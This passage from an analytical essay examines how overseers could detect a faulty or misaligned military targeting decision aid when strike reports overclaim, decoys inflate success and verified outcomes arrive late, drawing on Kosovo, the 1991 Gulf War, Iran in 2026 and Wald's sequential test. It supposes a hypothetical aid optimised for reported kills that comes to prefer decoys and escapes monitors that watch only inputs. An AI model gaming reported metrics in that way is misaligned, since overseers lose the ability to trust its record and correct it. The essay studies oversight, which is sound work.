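Some direct evidence of removal comes from Haun, who flew A-10 attack aircraft in the campaign. In 2010 he went back to a village where he had hit a small convoy. A resident told him that the self-propelled gun had burnt to the ground and that Serbian or NATO troops had towed the other vehicles away.

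Air Force Magazine belongs to an association that promotes air power, and the RAND study was for the Army, which has its own interest in showing what aircraft cannot do alone. The evidence is good for 26 destroyed tanks and self-propelled guns but mixed for the other 67, and nobody has published enough of the underlying record to establish how many NATO hit.

### The GAO's review of the 1991 Gulf War

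The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for Congress, compared the Pentagon's and its contractors' claims about the Gulf War with the records behind them. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) combines an Air Force database of strikes with the Defense Intelligence Agency's wartime damage reports and interviews with more than 100 pilots.

The Pentagon told Congress that 80% of the bombs dropped by the F-117 stealth aircraft had hit their targets. The GAO found that 535 of the 1,677 hits listed in the wing's own database, or 32%, either lacked video support or conflicted with other data. For 96 hits there was no video, and for another 69 the video was poor or did not show the bomb landing. Analysts had written remarks beside 49 hits that seemed to contradict them, such as "Hit on wrong bunker". And 360 hits had a recorded miss distance, in one case about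 540 feet.

Part of the explanation is that the wing had changed its definition of a hit. In peacetime training, a bomb that landed more than 3 feet from its aim point was a "gross error", and a bomb without video counted as a miss. In the war, officers counted a hit whenever the bomb had probably hurt the enemy. That standard is sensible for a radar, which a large bomb would destroy from 4 feet away. But officers also counted a hit when a bomb missed its bunker and struck the one next door. An overseer who used such a record to judge a decision aid would credit the aid with a success at a bunker that no bomb had struck.

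The GAO put the true hit rate between 55% and 80%, without concluding that all 535 doubtful hits were misses. That range gives an overclaim ratio between 1 and about 1.5. The GAO also found that pilots released bombs on only 75% of planned strikes, mainly because of bad weather. Multiplying the hit rate by this release rate gives a 41% to 60% chance that a planned strike would hit its target.

The Pentagon also reported a 98% "launching system success rate" for the Tomahawk cruise missile. This figure is accurate, since 282 of the 288 missiles launched went on to cruise flight, but it does not measure whether they hit anything. In April 1991 the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that 85% had hit their intended targets. A later study by the Center for Naval Analyses and the Defense Intelligence Agency found that about as many had failed to arrive as had hit. The exact percentages remain classified,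 but if the two groups were about equal, hits cannot have been much more than half of the missiles studied, and the overclaim ratio was at least about 1.7. Even this count of hits was generous, because it included missiles that landed in the dirt and caused minor fragment damage to the target.

One manufacturer advertised guided bombs as "one target, one bomb". The GAO sampled 20 targets and found that each had received at least two bombs, with an average of four. Planners may have sent the extra bombs as insurance, so this does not show that one bomb would have failed. At one Iraqi airfield, aircraft dropped at least seven guided bombs on a single bunker, although video showed that the third and fourth had already done the required damage. The later attacks went ahead because the right people had not received or had not understood that information.

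**Missing damage data.** The Defense Intelligence Agency had assessed only 357 of the 862 strategic targets in the GAO's analysis, or 41%. Commanders had chosen which targets to have assessed, so there is no way to know whether those targets were typical. Several types of aircraft had often hit the same target before anyone assessed it, so the damage couldn't be credited to one type. An overseer trying to credit damage to one of a decision aid's recommendations has the same difficulty.

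Counts of Iraqi tanks were no more reliable. The CIA estimated that aircraft had destroyed 43% of the 2,665 tanks in 12 divisions before the ground war, but it counted every tank that had not moved as destroyed, including any that had broken down. Army specialists examined 163 abandoned tanks and found 145 hits, of which only 28 came from aircraft. They examined whichever tanks they could find, so that sample may not have been typical either.

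The Air Force already knew that pilots overclaimed. When the video was inconclusive, its analysts credited A-10 pilots with one tank for every three they claimed, and F-111F pilots with one for every two. In effect, they assumed overclaim ratios of 3 and 2. F-117 crews got full credit on their word alone. The wing justified this by citing the aircraft's superior accuracy, but the record was supposed to establish that accuracy.

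**Objections to the review.** The GAO published a short summary in 1996, and Air Force Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* (1996) objected that it contained almost no supporting information and drew conclusions from faulty damage data. Paul Kaminski, a senior Pentagon official, added that the GAO had averaged together all the strikes between two damage assessments, treating an early attack on a well-defended target the same as a late one on a weak target. This is a serious objection to the GAO's comparisons between types of aircraft, but it does not affect the F-117 figures, which came from checking individual entries in the wing's own records.

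The Pentagon conceded that its 80% figure was "exaggerated information", but argued that hitting with "two out of every five bombs delivered" was still an enormous advance. That second figure understated its success. The GAO's 41% was its lowest estimate for planned strikes, including those on which pilots dropped nothing. For bombs that pilots did drop, its lowest estimate was 55%.

### Iranian missile launchers in 2026

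Israeli officials published a running total of Iranian launchers hit throughout the first weeks of the war. Within days, an official told JNS, a Jewish news agency, that strikes had dismantled about 200 launchers and made dozens more inoperable, or half of those active at the time. On 3 March, JNS (2026) reported a military statement that the number dismantled had reached 300. Two days later, Dawn's *Israeli military claims to knock out 300 Iranian ballistic missile launchers* (2026) gave much the same number but described the launchers as "struck and disabled" rather than dismantled. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), the claim had risen by about 8 March to 75% of launchers destroyed, from 65% two days earlier.

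The reported total of disabled launchers then stopped rising. The Algemeiner's *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (2026) reported on 11 March that about 160 of an estimated 500 launchers still worked, which puts 68% out of action. Israeli officials said they had destroyed a third of the launchers and damaged another third enough to make them unusable. The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the number of launchers was largely unchanged after a week of heavy bombing. Either the 75% figure was too high, or Iran was returning launchers to service about as fast as aircraft could hit them, or officials were counting different things.

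In early April, American intelligence agencies assessed that roughly half of Iran's launchers were still intact, according to three sources cited by Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*. Israeli officials put the share still operational at 20–25%. The main known difference is that Israel left out launchers that strikes had buried or trapped in tunnels, while the American total may have included them. A Pentagon spokesman called the report "completely wrong".

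In May, the American estimate of Iran's remaining missile capability rose. Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reports that Iran still fielded about 70% of its mobile launchers and had regained access to about 90% of its underground missile sites. American planners had few bombs that could reach deep bunkers and wanted to save some for a possible war in Asia, so they had often sealed the entrances instead of trying to destroy the bunkers. Launchers inside a sealed tunnel are unusable only until someone clears the rubble.

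A rough calculation shows how much the result depends on the definition of a "lost" launcher. Assume that Iran had 500 launchers before the war and that the Israeli and American figures for April were both right. The Israeli figure implies that Iran could use about 110 at once, and the American figure implies that 250 were intact, so about 140 were intact but buried. The other 250 were destroyed or damaged. If half of those were beyond repair, in line with Israel's even split in March, three definitions of "lost" give three different results.

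| What counts as lost | Launchers lost, out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anything Iran cannot use today | 390 | 78% |
| Anything destroyed or damaged | 250 | 50% |
| Only what Iran can never use again | 125 | 25% |

Even if every report is true, the widest definition gives a number about three times as large as the narrowest. Based on the last row, Iran would have 75% of its launchers once it had dug out the buried ones and repaired the damaged ones, which is close to the estimate for May. The match may be partly luck, because the May figure covers only mobile launchers and Iran may also have built new ones, which The Times of Israel's *IDF* (2026) describes as relatively simple.

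Each definition suits a different decision. Officials preparing a city for missiles need to know how many launchers Iran can use tonight. Someone judging a decision aid that recommends striking tunnel mouths needs to know whether those strikes achieved anything lasting, and the definition in the first row greatly overstates lasting success.

Political claims went further than any of these counts. In May, President Trump said that Iran had 18% of its missiles left, and in June he raised that to 21 or 22%, according to AFP's *Trump says Iran has '22 percent' of missiles left*. The intelligence estimate in May was about 70%. By November, American officials estimated that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half its pre-war stock, according to Ben Ari's Hebrew article *The intelligence assessment that contradicts the statements about "destruction"* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal.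 That estimate is a weak test of the spring claims because Iran had been firing missiles and rearming in the meantime.

### Why the claims run high

**Double counting.** Two pilots who attack the same tank an hour apart may each report a kill. Corley's team checked for this by marking any claim within two nautical miles of another as a multiple strike, and it still had to remove 10 tanks that it had counted twice. Aubin gives the sum as 26 wrecks plus 77 other validated strikes minus 10, which makes 93. According to Barry, the team could make a case for only 77 tanks, and then reclassified 16 multiple strikes as separate kills. Both versions add up to 93, so the total doesn't show which is right. In Iran, adding up strike reports could count one launcher as two without any pilot error, if crews repaired it after one strike and another then hit it.

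**Poor viewing conditions.** Over Kosovo, cloud covered at least half the sky 72% of the time, and pilots generally stayed at medium altitude to avoid anti-aircraft fire. Haun checked six of his own strikes on the ground. Witnesses confirmed his reports where he had seen and identified the target from the air. They did not confirm the one strike where he had inferred the target from heavy vehicle tracks leading to a large metal barn. Drone footage had shown military vehicles entering a similar building the day before. Haun calls this evidence anecdotal, and six strikes are very few, but the pattern matters for decision aids because so many recommendations rely on this kind of inference.

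Area bombing is even harder to check. After B-52s bombed around Mount Pastrik, a pilot told reporters that the attack had destroyed "quite a few vehicles". Nardulli and colleagues write that an extensive search of the area found no destroyed equipment, or even fragments of it.

People tend to loosen a definition once the fighting starts. The F-117 wing replaced a 3-foot limit with a judgement about whether a bomb had probably done some harm, and Israel went from counting "dismantled" launchers to counting "disabled" ones within two days. The new definition may suit the commander better, but it misleads readers when somebody puts the old and new numbers in the same series or repeats "disabled" as "destroyed".

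Pressure to show progress can inflate strike counts. Barry's letter quotes Clark as saying he could not tell NATO's political leaders "we made a mistake" about the tanks. This is a critic's account of a private conversation, and Clark did publish lower figures in September. But ministers had by then repeated the June numbers in public, which created an incentive to stand by them. Armed services also use such counts to argue over budgets, and manufacturers use them to sell weapons. The GAO found that some contractors had relied on hearsay. Pressure can also lower counts. The Serbian general who admitted losing 13 tanks also claimed to have shot down 47 NATO aircraft.

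Haun objects to the tank count itself, which he compares to the body counts of the Vietnam War. Aircraft that frighten an army into hiding its tanks will destroy few of them, so a low count can mean either that the strikes failed or that they worked.

### Correcting an aid's record for overclaiming

An overseer who knows that reports overstate success might divide every aid's reported successes by the same ratio. This gives a more realistic total, but it cannot change which aid looks better.

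The invented launcher example from earlier shows why. At tunnel mouths like Site A, first reports list 30 launchers destroyed per 100 strikes when the true number is 40, an overclaim ratio of 0.75. In the open, at places like Site B, they list 90 when the true number is 18, a ratio of 5. If past strikes were an even mix of the two, the overall ratio would be about 2.1. Dividing the reported counts by 2.1 gives 43 launchers per 100 strikes for the misaligned aid, which prefers Site B, and 14 for the sound aid, so the misaligned aid still appears three times as good.

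The overseer therefore needs a separate ratio for each kind of target, and probably for each kind of weapon and viewing condition. That requires verified outcomes from both open ground and tunnels, and they are hardest to get from tunnels. If surveyors check only the burnt vehicles they can reach by road, they will learn how much to discount reports of strikes in the open, but they will not be able to tell that reports from the tunnels understated success.

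## Allowing for decoys

Correcting a record for overclaims becomes harder when the enemy plants decoys, which are false targets meant to be mistaken for real ones. A bomb that hits a decoy produces a report of success, which improves the record of the decision aid that recommended the strike, even though the recommendation was wrong. If the same bomb had landed on empty ground, the strike would usually have been reported as a failure and counted against the aid.

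An aid can mistake a decoy for a real target without being misaligned, but the error makes the record that an overseer would need to detect misalignment less reliable. An aid optimised for reported kills could come to select decoys over real targets without anyone noticing.

### How decoys improve a bad record

In an example with invented numbers, an aid recommends striking 100 sites as missile launchers, and aircraft strike them all. Sixty sites hold real launchers and 40 hold decoys. First reports list 60% of the real launchers and 90% of the decoys as destroyed, because decoys stay in the open while crews hide real launchers or drive them away. For simplicity, the example assumes that every real launcher reported destroyed was destroyed.

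The reports then list 36 real launchers (60% of 60) and 36 decoys (90% of 40), or 72 kills in all. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a reported kill was a real launcher:

(0.6 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.36 ÷ 0.72 = 50%

Before the strike, the chance that any one site held a real launcher was 60%. A report of success lowers it to 50%, so an overseer would be wrong to treat a reported kill as evidence that the aid found a launcher. A report of failure raises it to 86%, since 24 of the 28 failures came from strikes on real launchers.

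With decoys at the 40 false sites, the overseer sees a success rate of 72%. If those sites had been empty ground, and the reports had said so, aircraft would still have destroyed 36 launchers, but the overseer would have seen a success rate of 36% and started asking questions.

The record keeps improving as the aid gets worse:

| Decoys among the 100 sites | Reported kills | Launchers really destroyed | Share of reported kills that are real |
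|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| 10 | 63 | 54 | 86% |
| 40 | 72 | 36 | 50% |
| 80 | 84 | 12 | 14% |

An overseer could in principle estimate the number of decoys from the number of reported kills, but the estimate is very sensitive to the percentage of real launchers that reports catch. If reports catch 60%, then 72 reported kills imply 40 decoys, but if they catch 66%, the same 72 kills imply only 25. Nobody can know the true percentage without verified outcomes.

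### British decoy fires, 1940–41

On the night of 14 November 1940, a specialist German unit dropped incendiary bombs on Coventry, and hundreds of bombers followed and aimed at the flames. Because bomber crews took fire as the sign of the right target, the British Air Ministry began lighting decoy fires. The Air Historical Branch's *Decoy and Deception*, a draft monograph on the RAF's wartime methods, describes these decoys, code-named Starfish. Each burned about 30 tons of diesel, paraffin, scrap wood and sawdust over four hours, and its crew lit it electrically from a shelter about 800 yards away.

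*The Blitz*, a chapter of the RAF's official history, describes how German bombers set out on 8 May 1941 for Nottingham and for the Rolls-Royce works at Derby. British jamming of the German navigation beams led the Derby force to bomb moorland north-east of the town. A crew lit a decoy fire outside Nottingham, and many pilots bound for Nottingham mistook it for Derby already burning. Thinking they were slightly off course, they steered further east and dropped 230 high-explosive bombs on farmland in the Vale of Belvoir, killing two cows and two chickens. The next morning, the Germans issued communiqués claiming great success at both towns, including heavy damage to Rolls-Royce.

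People in Britain could count the craters the same day. The RAF history mentions no German correction. A communiqué is also propaganda, so this one doesn't prove that German commanders believed its claims. But the pilots' change of course shows that the fire had misled them. They made their next error because they used one false result to judge where they were.

Starfish often worked. *The Night Offensive Against British Industry and Communications*, from another British official history, reports that 16 of the 17 fires lit in March 1941 had some success. But decoys drew only a small part of the German effort, about 5% by November 1940, when most of them were dummy airfields.

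The dummy airfields give a better idea of how long an attacker takes to recognize decoys. The first daytime site opened in January 1940, and German aircraft attacked the daytime sites 36 times in all, the last time in June 1941. In October 1941 the British shot down a German reconnaissance aircraft and recovered a map that marked half of the remaining daytime sites as decoys. By then the Germans had been able to photograph the oldest of them for 21 months.

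### The hunt for Scud launchers in 1991

During the Gulf War, Iraq fired modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers. According to Air Force Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*, a launcher could be five miles from its firing point within ten minutes, which left a pilot about 78 square miles to search.

Aircrews reported destroying around 80 mobile launchers, and American special forces claimed at least nine more. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), led by the historian Eliot Cohen, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. It judged that most of the reports came from attacks that did destroy something, but mostly decoys, tanker trucks or other objects that looked like launchers to an infrared or radar sensor. UN inspectors also found no hard evidence that aircraft had destroyed a launcher.

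The survey allowed that a few launchers might have been lost. It estimated that Iraq started the war with thirty-odd launchers at most, and 19 are known to have survived. If Iraq started with 35, it lost no more than 16, so the roughly 89 claimed kills give an overclaim ratio of at least 5.5. Some of the claims may have been real kills of a different weapon, because A-10 pilots could have mistaken short-range rocket launchers for Scud launchers.

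Two kinds of evidence made the claims look sound during the war, and the first was video. On 30 January, US Central Command showed reporters a recording from an F-15E and said that it showed at least three mobile launchers. According to the survey, these vehicles were far more likely to have been commercial fuel trucks. The trucks had not been planted as decoys and may have had drivers in them, but they made the feedback wrong in the same way a decoy would.

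The other was a fall in the number of missiles. Iraq fired 4.7 a day in the first week and 1.5 a day over the rest of the war, with a lull in the third and fourth weeks before launches picked up again in the fifth. According to the survey, the hunt probably slowed the launches by harassing the crews. Commanders could easily mistake this real effect for confirmation of kills that had not happened.

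In a trial in late 1990, before the war, American crews flew at night against a real Scud launcher. It proved "virtually impossible to find", even though they had its exact coordinates. During the war, patrolling crews saw 42 launches but located the launcher well enough to release a weapon only eight times. Anyone who had compared the claims with the trial would have had good reason to doubt them in January.

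The correction came slowly. In a September 1991 report quoted in Air Force Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*, the Air Force conceded that air attacks had never fully suppressed the mobile missiles. The full extent of the decoy programme emerged some months after the war, and the survey appeared two years after it. UN observers who oversaw the destruction of Iraq's launchers and decoys reported that, even on the ground, they couldn't tell the best decoys from real launchers by eye beyond 25 yards.

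### Ukraine's wooden HIMARS in 2022

HIMARS is an American truck-mounted rocket launcher that Ukraine used to hit Russian depots up to 50 miles away. In late August 2022, The Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies. Russian drones spotted the copies and sent their locations to ships in the Black Sea, which fired at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles at them within a few weeks.

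Russian officials were announcing new strikes on Western rocket launchers nearly every week. An American diplomat said, "They've claimed to have hit more HIMARS than we have even sent." The Pentagon said it had sent 16 and could account for every one.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on the Scuds. The figure of ten missiles comes from an unnamed Ukrainian official, and the newspaper could not independently verify how many launchers had survived. Decoys also may not have caused the Russian overclaims, since officials can exaggerate without having been fooled. George Barros, a researcher quoted by the newspaper, said only that Russian forces "very well may be" overstating their results after hitting decoys.

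The case does show an easy way to catch a false total early. If the reports list more kills than the enemy has launchers, some must be wrong. The number of HIMARS was public, so anyone in Moscow could have made this comparison within weeks. In 1991 it would have required a reliable count of Iraq's launchers, and even after the war the survey had only a range. The check can also miss false reports, because ten false kills out of 16 launchers would have passed it.

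### How an enemy learns what a detector responds to

The side that plants a decoy finds out almost at once whether it worked. Ukraine, for example, built more wooden decoy launchers after seeing the first ones draw missiles. The overseer on the other side may not find out for months, and the enemy can improve its decoys several times in the meantime.

Automated detection could widen that gap. Copies of one image model tend to make the same error on the same picture, whereas human analysts differ from one another and get suspicious on different days. An enemy can exploit this without having the software, by putting out several decoy designs and keeping the ones that draw fire. It can also train its own detector on similar pictures and test designs on that, because models trained on similar pictures often share weaknesses.

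The most effective decoy may not look much like a launcher to a person. Image models sometimes rely on textures or patterns that people would ignore, and an input built to exploit this is called an adversarial example. A pattern can attract a detector to a worthless object or hide a real vehicle from it. Such patterns are easier to get working on a computer than in a field, where the angle, light and weather change, and an update to the model may stop them working. Little is public about how well they work against the detectors that armies now use.

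A good score against known decoys can go out of date and mislead an overseer, even if the aid hasn't changed. British crews worked their dummy airfields differently in different parts of the country, and the Air Historical Branch considered this variety important to their success. A German analyst who had learned to recognise one site could not necessarily recognise the next.

### When suspicion goes too far

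An overseer who has read about the Scud hunt may start to suspect decoys too often. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the overseer adds a check that rejects 80% of decoys but also 20% of real launchers.

| | If 40 of 100 sites are decoys | If 5 of 100 sites are decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys correctly rejected | 32 | 4 |
| Real launchers wrongly rejected | 12 | 19 |
| Reported kills, without the check and with it | 72, then 36 | about 62, then 47 |
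| Launchers really destroyed, without the check and with it | 36, then 29 | 57, then about 46 |

Where decoys are common, the check saves 44 strikes but rejects about seven real launchers, which may be worthwhile for an army short of missiles. Where decoys are rare, it rejects nearly five real launchers for every decoy it catches. The check is the same in both columns, so the overseer can't decide whether to use it from its quality alone. The overseer also needs a recent estimate of how common decoys are among this kind of target.

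Wrong rejections are also harder to discover than wrong strikes. A strike on a decoy leaves something to inspect, but when an officer dismisses a real launcher, no damage report comes back. The mistake surfaces only if the launcher fires and somebody traces the missile to that site.

Deception can make people distrust equipment that still has some use, as happened with German bomber crews in 1940. They had navigated by a radio beam called Knickebein, which the British learned to jam and distort. Prisoners said that experienced crews could disregard the interference. By November, however, pilots in general distrusted the beam, partly because British fighters were said to be hunting along it, though those fighters had not shot down a single bomber.

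An enemy can benefit from this kind of doubt. Ukrainian officials described the wooden launchers to a newspaper during the war. Whatever their motive, a Russian officer who read the article had a new reason to hesitate before striking a real launcher.

### Evidence that separates a decoy from a real target

A warm engine distinguishes a launcher that has just driven from a wooden copy, unless the copy has a heater. *Russia Deploys Missile Decoys in Ukraine* (Gluck, 2022) describes decoys that Russia's Iskander missiles release in flight, which produce both heat and radio signals to mislead air defences. They protect a missile rather than a parked vehicle, but they show that a small device can produce both signals. Heat can also mislead when there is no decoy. A real launcher that has stood all night is cold, and the GAO found that cloud, smoke and even high humidity seriously degraded infrared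 sensors in the Gulf War. Pilots told the GAO that they couldn't tell a tank from a truck, or whether a target had already been hit.

Movement is harder to fake, especially over several days. The Air Historical Branch names the lack of people and vehicles as a main weakness of dummy sites by day, since successive photographs show that nothing has changed. Its remedy was to put dummy aircraft on airfields where ground crews were still working, so the movement was real. At night, one man swinging a lamp could pass for a taxiing aircraft. Timing also gave some decoys away. British pilots often saw German dummy lights come on just as they approached, so British crews ran their own for 14 to 20 hours a week, whether or not anyone was coming. A lack of movement proves little, however, because a real launcher also keeps still while it is hiding.

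A working unit normally uses its radios and a plywood decoy doesn't transmit, so radio signals can help tell them apart. But transmitters are cheap, and the British monograph recommends fake wireless messages as part of any large deception. Real units may also stay silent. Iraqi launcher crews mostly avoided transmitting before a launch and probably took their orders by landline or courier, so an analyst who required radio signals would have dismissed the real launchers.

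Debris should be the best evidence of whether a target was real, because a destroyed launcher leaves axles, an engine block and missile parts, while a decoy of wood and canvas leaves very little. But this evidence comes late, and usually from ground that the enemy holds. It can also mislead. An old lorry or a tank of fuel inside a decoy will supply scrap metal and a convincing fire, and in Kosovo some of the bombed equipment was real but obsolete. Crews at British decoy sites also faked damage from earlier raids, according to Goldsmiths' *New research sheds light on forgotten WWII decoy sites*.

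Each of these signs becomes less useful if the enemy starts to imitate it. In the example of the 100 sites, if 90% of real launchers give off heat but only 30% of decoys do, finding heat at a site raises the chance of a real launcher from 60% to 82%. If the enemy then fits heaters to its decoys so that 90% of them are warm too, finding heat leaves the chance at 60%.

The same thing happens if the aid picked the sites by their heat. Nearly every site on its list will then be warm, including the decoys, so an analyst who confirms a target by its heat only repeats the aid's test. The overseer therefore has to know which signs the aid used and check a different one. It also helps to make separate entries for what the weapon did to the object and what the object was. For most of the Scud claims, the first entry would have been "destroyed" and the second "unknown".

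## Calculating how long a fault would stay hidden

Even an overseer who sees past the decoys and overclaims, and learns what really happened in some strikes, needs time to notice that an aid has gone wrong. A simple formula gives a rough idea of how long:

time to detection = reporting delay + (verified outcomes needed ÷ verified outcomes produced per day)

The hidden period begins when the fault does, for instance when a bad software update goes live. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the reporting delay the "blind period". This delay lasts days or weeks in card fraud and can last years in medicine. The number of verified outcomes needed to detect the fault depends on how much worse the faulty aid is than a sound one and how sure the overseer wants to be. The number of verified outcomes produced per day is the number of daily recommendations multiplied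 by the share that somebody eventually verifies.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, developed a way to reduce the number of outcomes needed for a decision, originally for factory quality control. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes a rule for collecting cases one at a time until the evidence is strong enough to choose.

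Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sound aid is right 90% of the time and a faulty one 80%. The overseer accepts a 5% chance of withdrawing a sound aid and a 5% chance of clearing a faulty one, and keeps a score that starts at 1 and changes after every verified outcome. A wrong recommendation doubles the score, because a faulty aid is twice as likely to make one (20% against 10%). A right recommendation multiplies the score by 8/9, because a faulty aid is slightly less likely to make one (80% against 90%). The overseer withdraws the aid if the score reaches 19 (95% divided by 5%) and clears it if the score falls to 1/19.

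Five wrong recommendations in a row would be enough to withdraw the aid, and 25 right ones in a row would be enough to clear it. Real results are mixed, and it takes about six right recommendations to cancel out a wrong one. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to work out how long the test takes on average when the aid is faulty:

average change per outcome = 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(8/9) ≈ 0.044

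average total when the test ends = 0.95 × ln 19 − 0.05 × ln 19 ≈ 2.65

outcomes needed = 2.65 ÷ 0.044 ≈ 60

Clearing a sound aid takes a little longer, about 72 outcomes. A test that fixed the number of outcomes in advance would need about 130 for the same error rates. The figure of 60 is an average, and an unlucky sequence can easily take twice as many.

If people verify 2% of recommendations, it takes 3,000 recommendations to get 60 verified outcomes. An aid that makes 1,000 a day reaches 3,000 in three days, but with a 30-day delay the last result arrives on day 33. By then the aid has made 33,000 recommendations, including about 3,300 more wrong ones than a sound aid would have made.

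| Change to the example | Verified outcomes needed | Days to detection | Recommendations by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 33 | 33,000 |
| 10-day delay instead of 30 | 60 | 13 | 13,000 |
| 10% verified instead of 2% | 60 | 31 | 31,000 |
| 0.1% verified instead of 2% | 60 | 90 | 90,000 |
| Faulty aid right 85% of the time instead of 80% | 217 | 41 | 41,000 |
| 340 recommendations a day instead of 1,000 | 60 | 39 | 13,000 |

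In most of these rows, the delay in getting results accounts for nearly all the time a fault stays hidden. Verifying five times as many strikes saves only two or three days, while getting results 20 days sooner saves 20. Verifying more strikes is valuable when almost none are being verified, as in the 0.1% row. The last row uses the average pace of American strikes in the first 38 days of the war in Iran. At that pace, with the other numbers unchanged, a fault present on the first day would have shown up just after those 38 days ended.

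### Checking more cases after the first suspicion

The formula assumes that people verify a fixed share of recommendations. An overseer might do better by verifying few cases at first and many more once something looks wrong. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) proves a limit on how quickly this approach can detect a fault. In the worst case, an overseer who decides what to check based only on earlier checks must wait for the next scheduled check and then gather the evidence. If someone checks every hundredth case, a fault that begins just after a check goes undetected for the next 99 cases.

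Cao also tested this on a model that predicts income from American survey data. When the model's error rate rose but its inputs stayed the same, a monitor that relied only on checked cases took an average of 4,906 predictions to raise the alarm if 1% of predictions could be checked, and 18,957 if only 0.2% could.

In those experiments, each check gave its answer at once. With a 30-day delay, an overseer who sees the first bad results on day 30 and orders more checks on new strikes will get the answers on day 60 at the earliest. That is later than the 33 days the fixed rate takes. Extra checks on old strikes could be faster if the wreckage and records still exist.

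Another possible shortcut is to watch for changes in the aid's inputs, which are available immediately, but such changes may be harmless. Cao found that people in Washington, DC and South Dakota differed by similar amounts from the Californians on whom the model had trained, yet the model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

A fault can also leave the inputs unchanged. Solozobov simulated faults in a fraud detector using about 590,000 transactions. The monitor caught every fault that changed the inputs and missed those that changed only the link between inputs and outcomes. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) got a similar result in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* with a model that predicts who has sought mental health treatment. The share of its positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%, and none of three kinds of input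 monitor gave a reliable alarm. Misalignment could easily be a fault of this kind, since a wrong goal changes the aid's recommendations but need not change its inputs.

### When reports hide failures

The 60 outcomes in the example are verified. Suppose the overseer instead uses the striking unit's own reports, which list half of all failures as successes. The faulty aid is wrong 20% of the time, but only half of those errors appear in the reports, so it scores 90%, the score the overseer expects from a sound aid. An overseer who trusts the reports has a 5% chance of withdrawing the faulty aid, the same as the chance of withdrawing a sound one by mistake. More reports do not help, so in practice the overseer never detects the fault. The overclaim ratio in this case is 1.125, lower than nearly all of the historical ratios.

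An overseer who knows that reports miss half of the failures can adjust for this by assuming that a sound aid should score 95% and a faulty one 90%. These scores are harder to tell apart, so the test needs about 128 reports. If every strike produces a report, 1,000 strikes a day would still supply that many in about three hours.

The correction has to be roughly right. An overseer who assumes the reports hide 50% of failures will probably clear the faulty aid if the true share is more than about 64%, and will probably withdraw a sound one if it is less than about 28%. Estimating the true share requires verified failures, and a sound aid produces only about 10 in every 100 verified outcomes. If the reports had hidden 5 of those 10, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%, so even 100 verified outcomes would leave the overseer unsure whether the correction was safe to use.

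The invented launcher example is worse, because the reports favour the misaligned aid. That aid destroys a launcher in only 18% of strikes, while the sound one does so in 40%, so with verified outcomes Wald's test would expose the misaligned aid after about 24 strikes on average. But first reports record a kill in 90% of the misaligned aid's strikes. Each reported kill multiplies its score by 0.45, so the test clears it after four in a row, and the chance that its first four strikes are all reported as kills is about two in three.

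### The rule of three for rare faults

An aid with a fault that appears in one case in 1,000 will score almost the same as an aid without it, so the overseer has to see the fault itself rather than compare scores. The chance that none of *n* verified cases contains the fault is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3,000. By what statisticians call the rule of three, dividing 3 by the fault rate gives the approximate number of verified cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

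In the running example, 3,000 verified outcomes take 150 days to produce and another 30 to arrive. By then, the aid would have made 180,000 recommendations, about 180 of them affected by the fault.

Reviewers may also see the fault without recognising it. Among 3,000 verified outcomes from an otherwise sound aid, about 300 will be ordinary wrong recommendations and about 3 will come from the rare fault. Reviewers have to notice that those 3 differ from the ordinary errors.

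The rule also works in reverse. If a particular fault appears in none of *n* verified cases, the overseer can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3/*n*. After 60 verified cases without the fault, the overseer can rule out only rates above 5%. An aid that makes 1,000 recommendations a day could still show the fault in up to 50 of them.

Some faults are rare overall but happen every time in one situation. Suppose an aid misjudges every launcher parked under a bridge, and such launchers make up one recommendation in 1,000. An overseer verifying cases at random would again need about 3,000 to find the fault, but one who already suspected bridges would need only a handful. It therefore helps to think about how an aid might fail before deciding which strikes to verify.

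### Targets that nobody struck

All of these calculations use only targets that the aid recommended and somebody struck. If the aid dismisses a target, nobody strikes it, so no damage assessment follows. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty and illustrated it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Doctors send only some patients for the definitive test, and counting only those patients can make a diagnostic method look better or worse than it is.

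Suppose an aid looks at 1,000 sites, recommends 200 and dismisses 800. Aircraft strike all 200, and verification shows that 160 held launchers, so 80% of the aid's recommendations were correct. But nobody knows how many of the other 800 sites held launchers. The aid could have found anywhere from 17% of the launcher sites, if all 800 held launchers, to 100%, if none did.

Even a small check of the dismissed sites narrows this range a great deal. If analysts look closely at 50 of them, chosen at random, and find no launcher, the rule of three says that at most about 6% of the 800 had one. That would be 48 launchers, so the aid found at least 77% of the total. (Random sampling of past cases comes up again in a later section.)

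A misaligned aid's record may lack the outcomes that matter most. In the launcher example, the record contains hardly any strikes on tunnel mouths. Verified outcomes will show the aid's low success rate against vehicles in the open, but an overseer who doesn't know that strikes on tunnel mouths are more likely to succeed may conclude that launchers are simply hard to hit.

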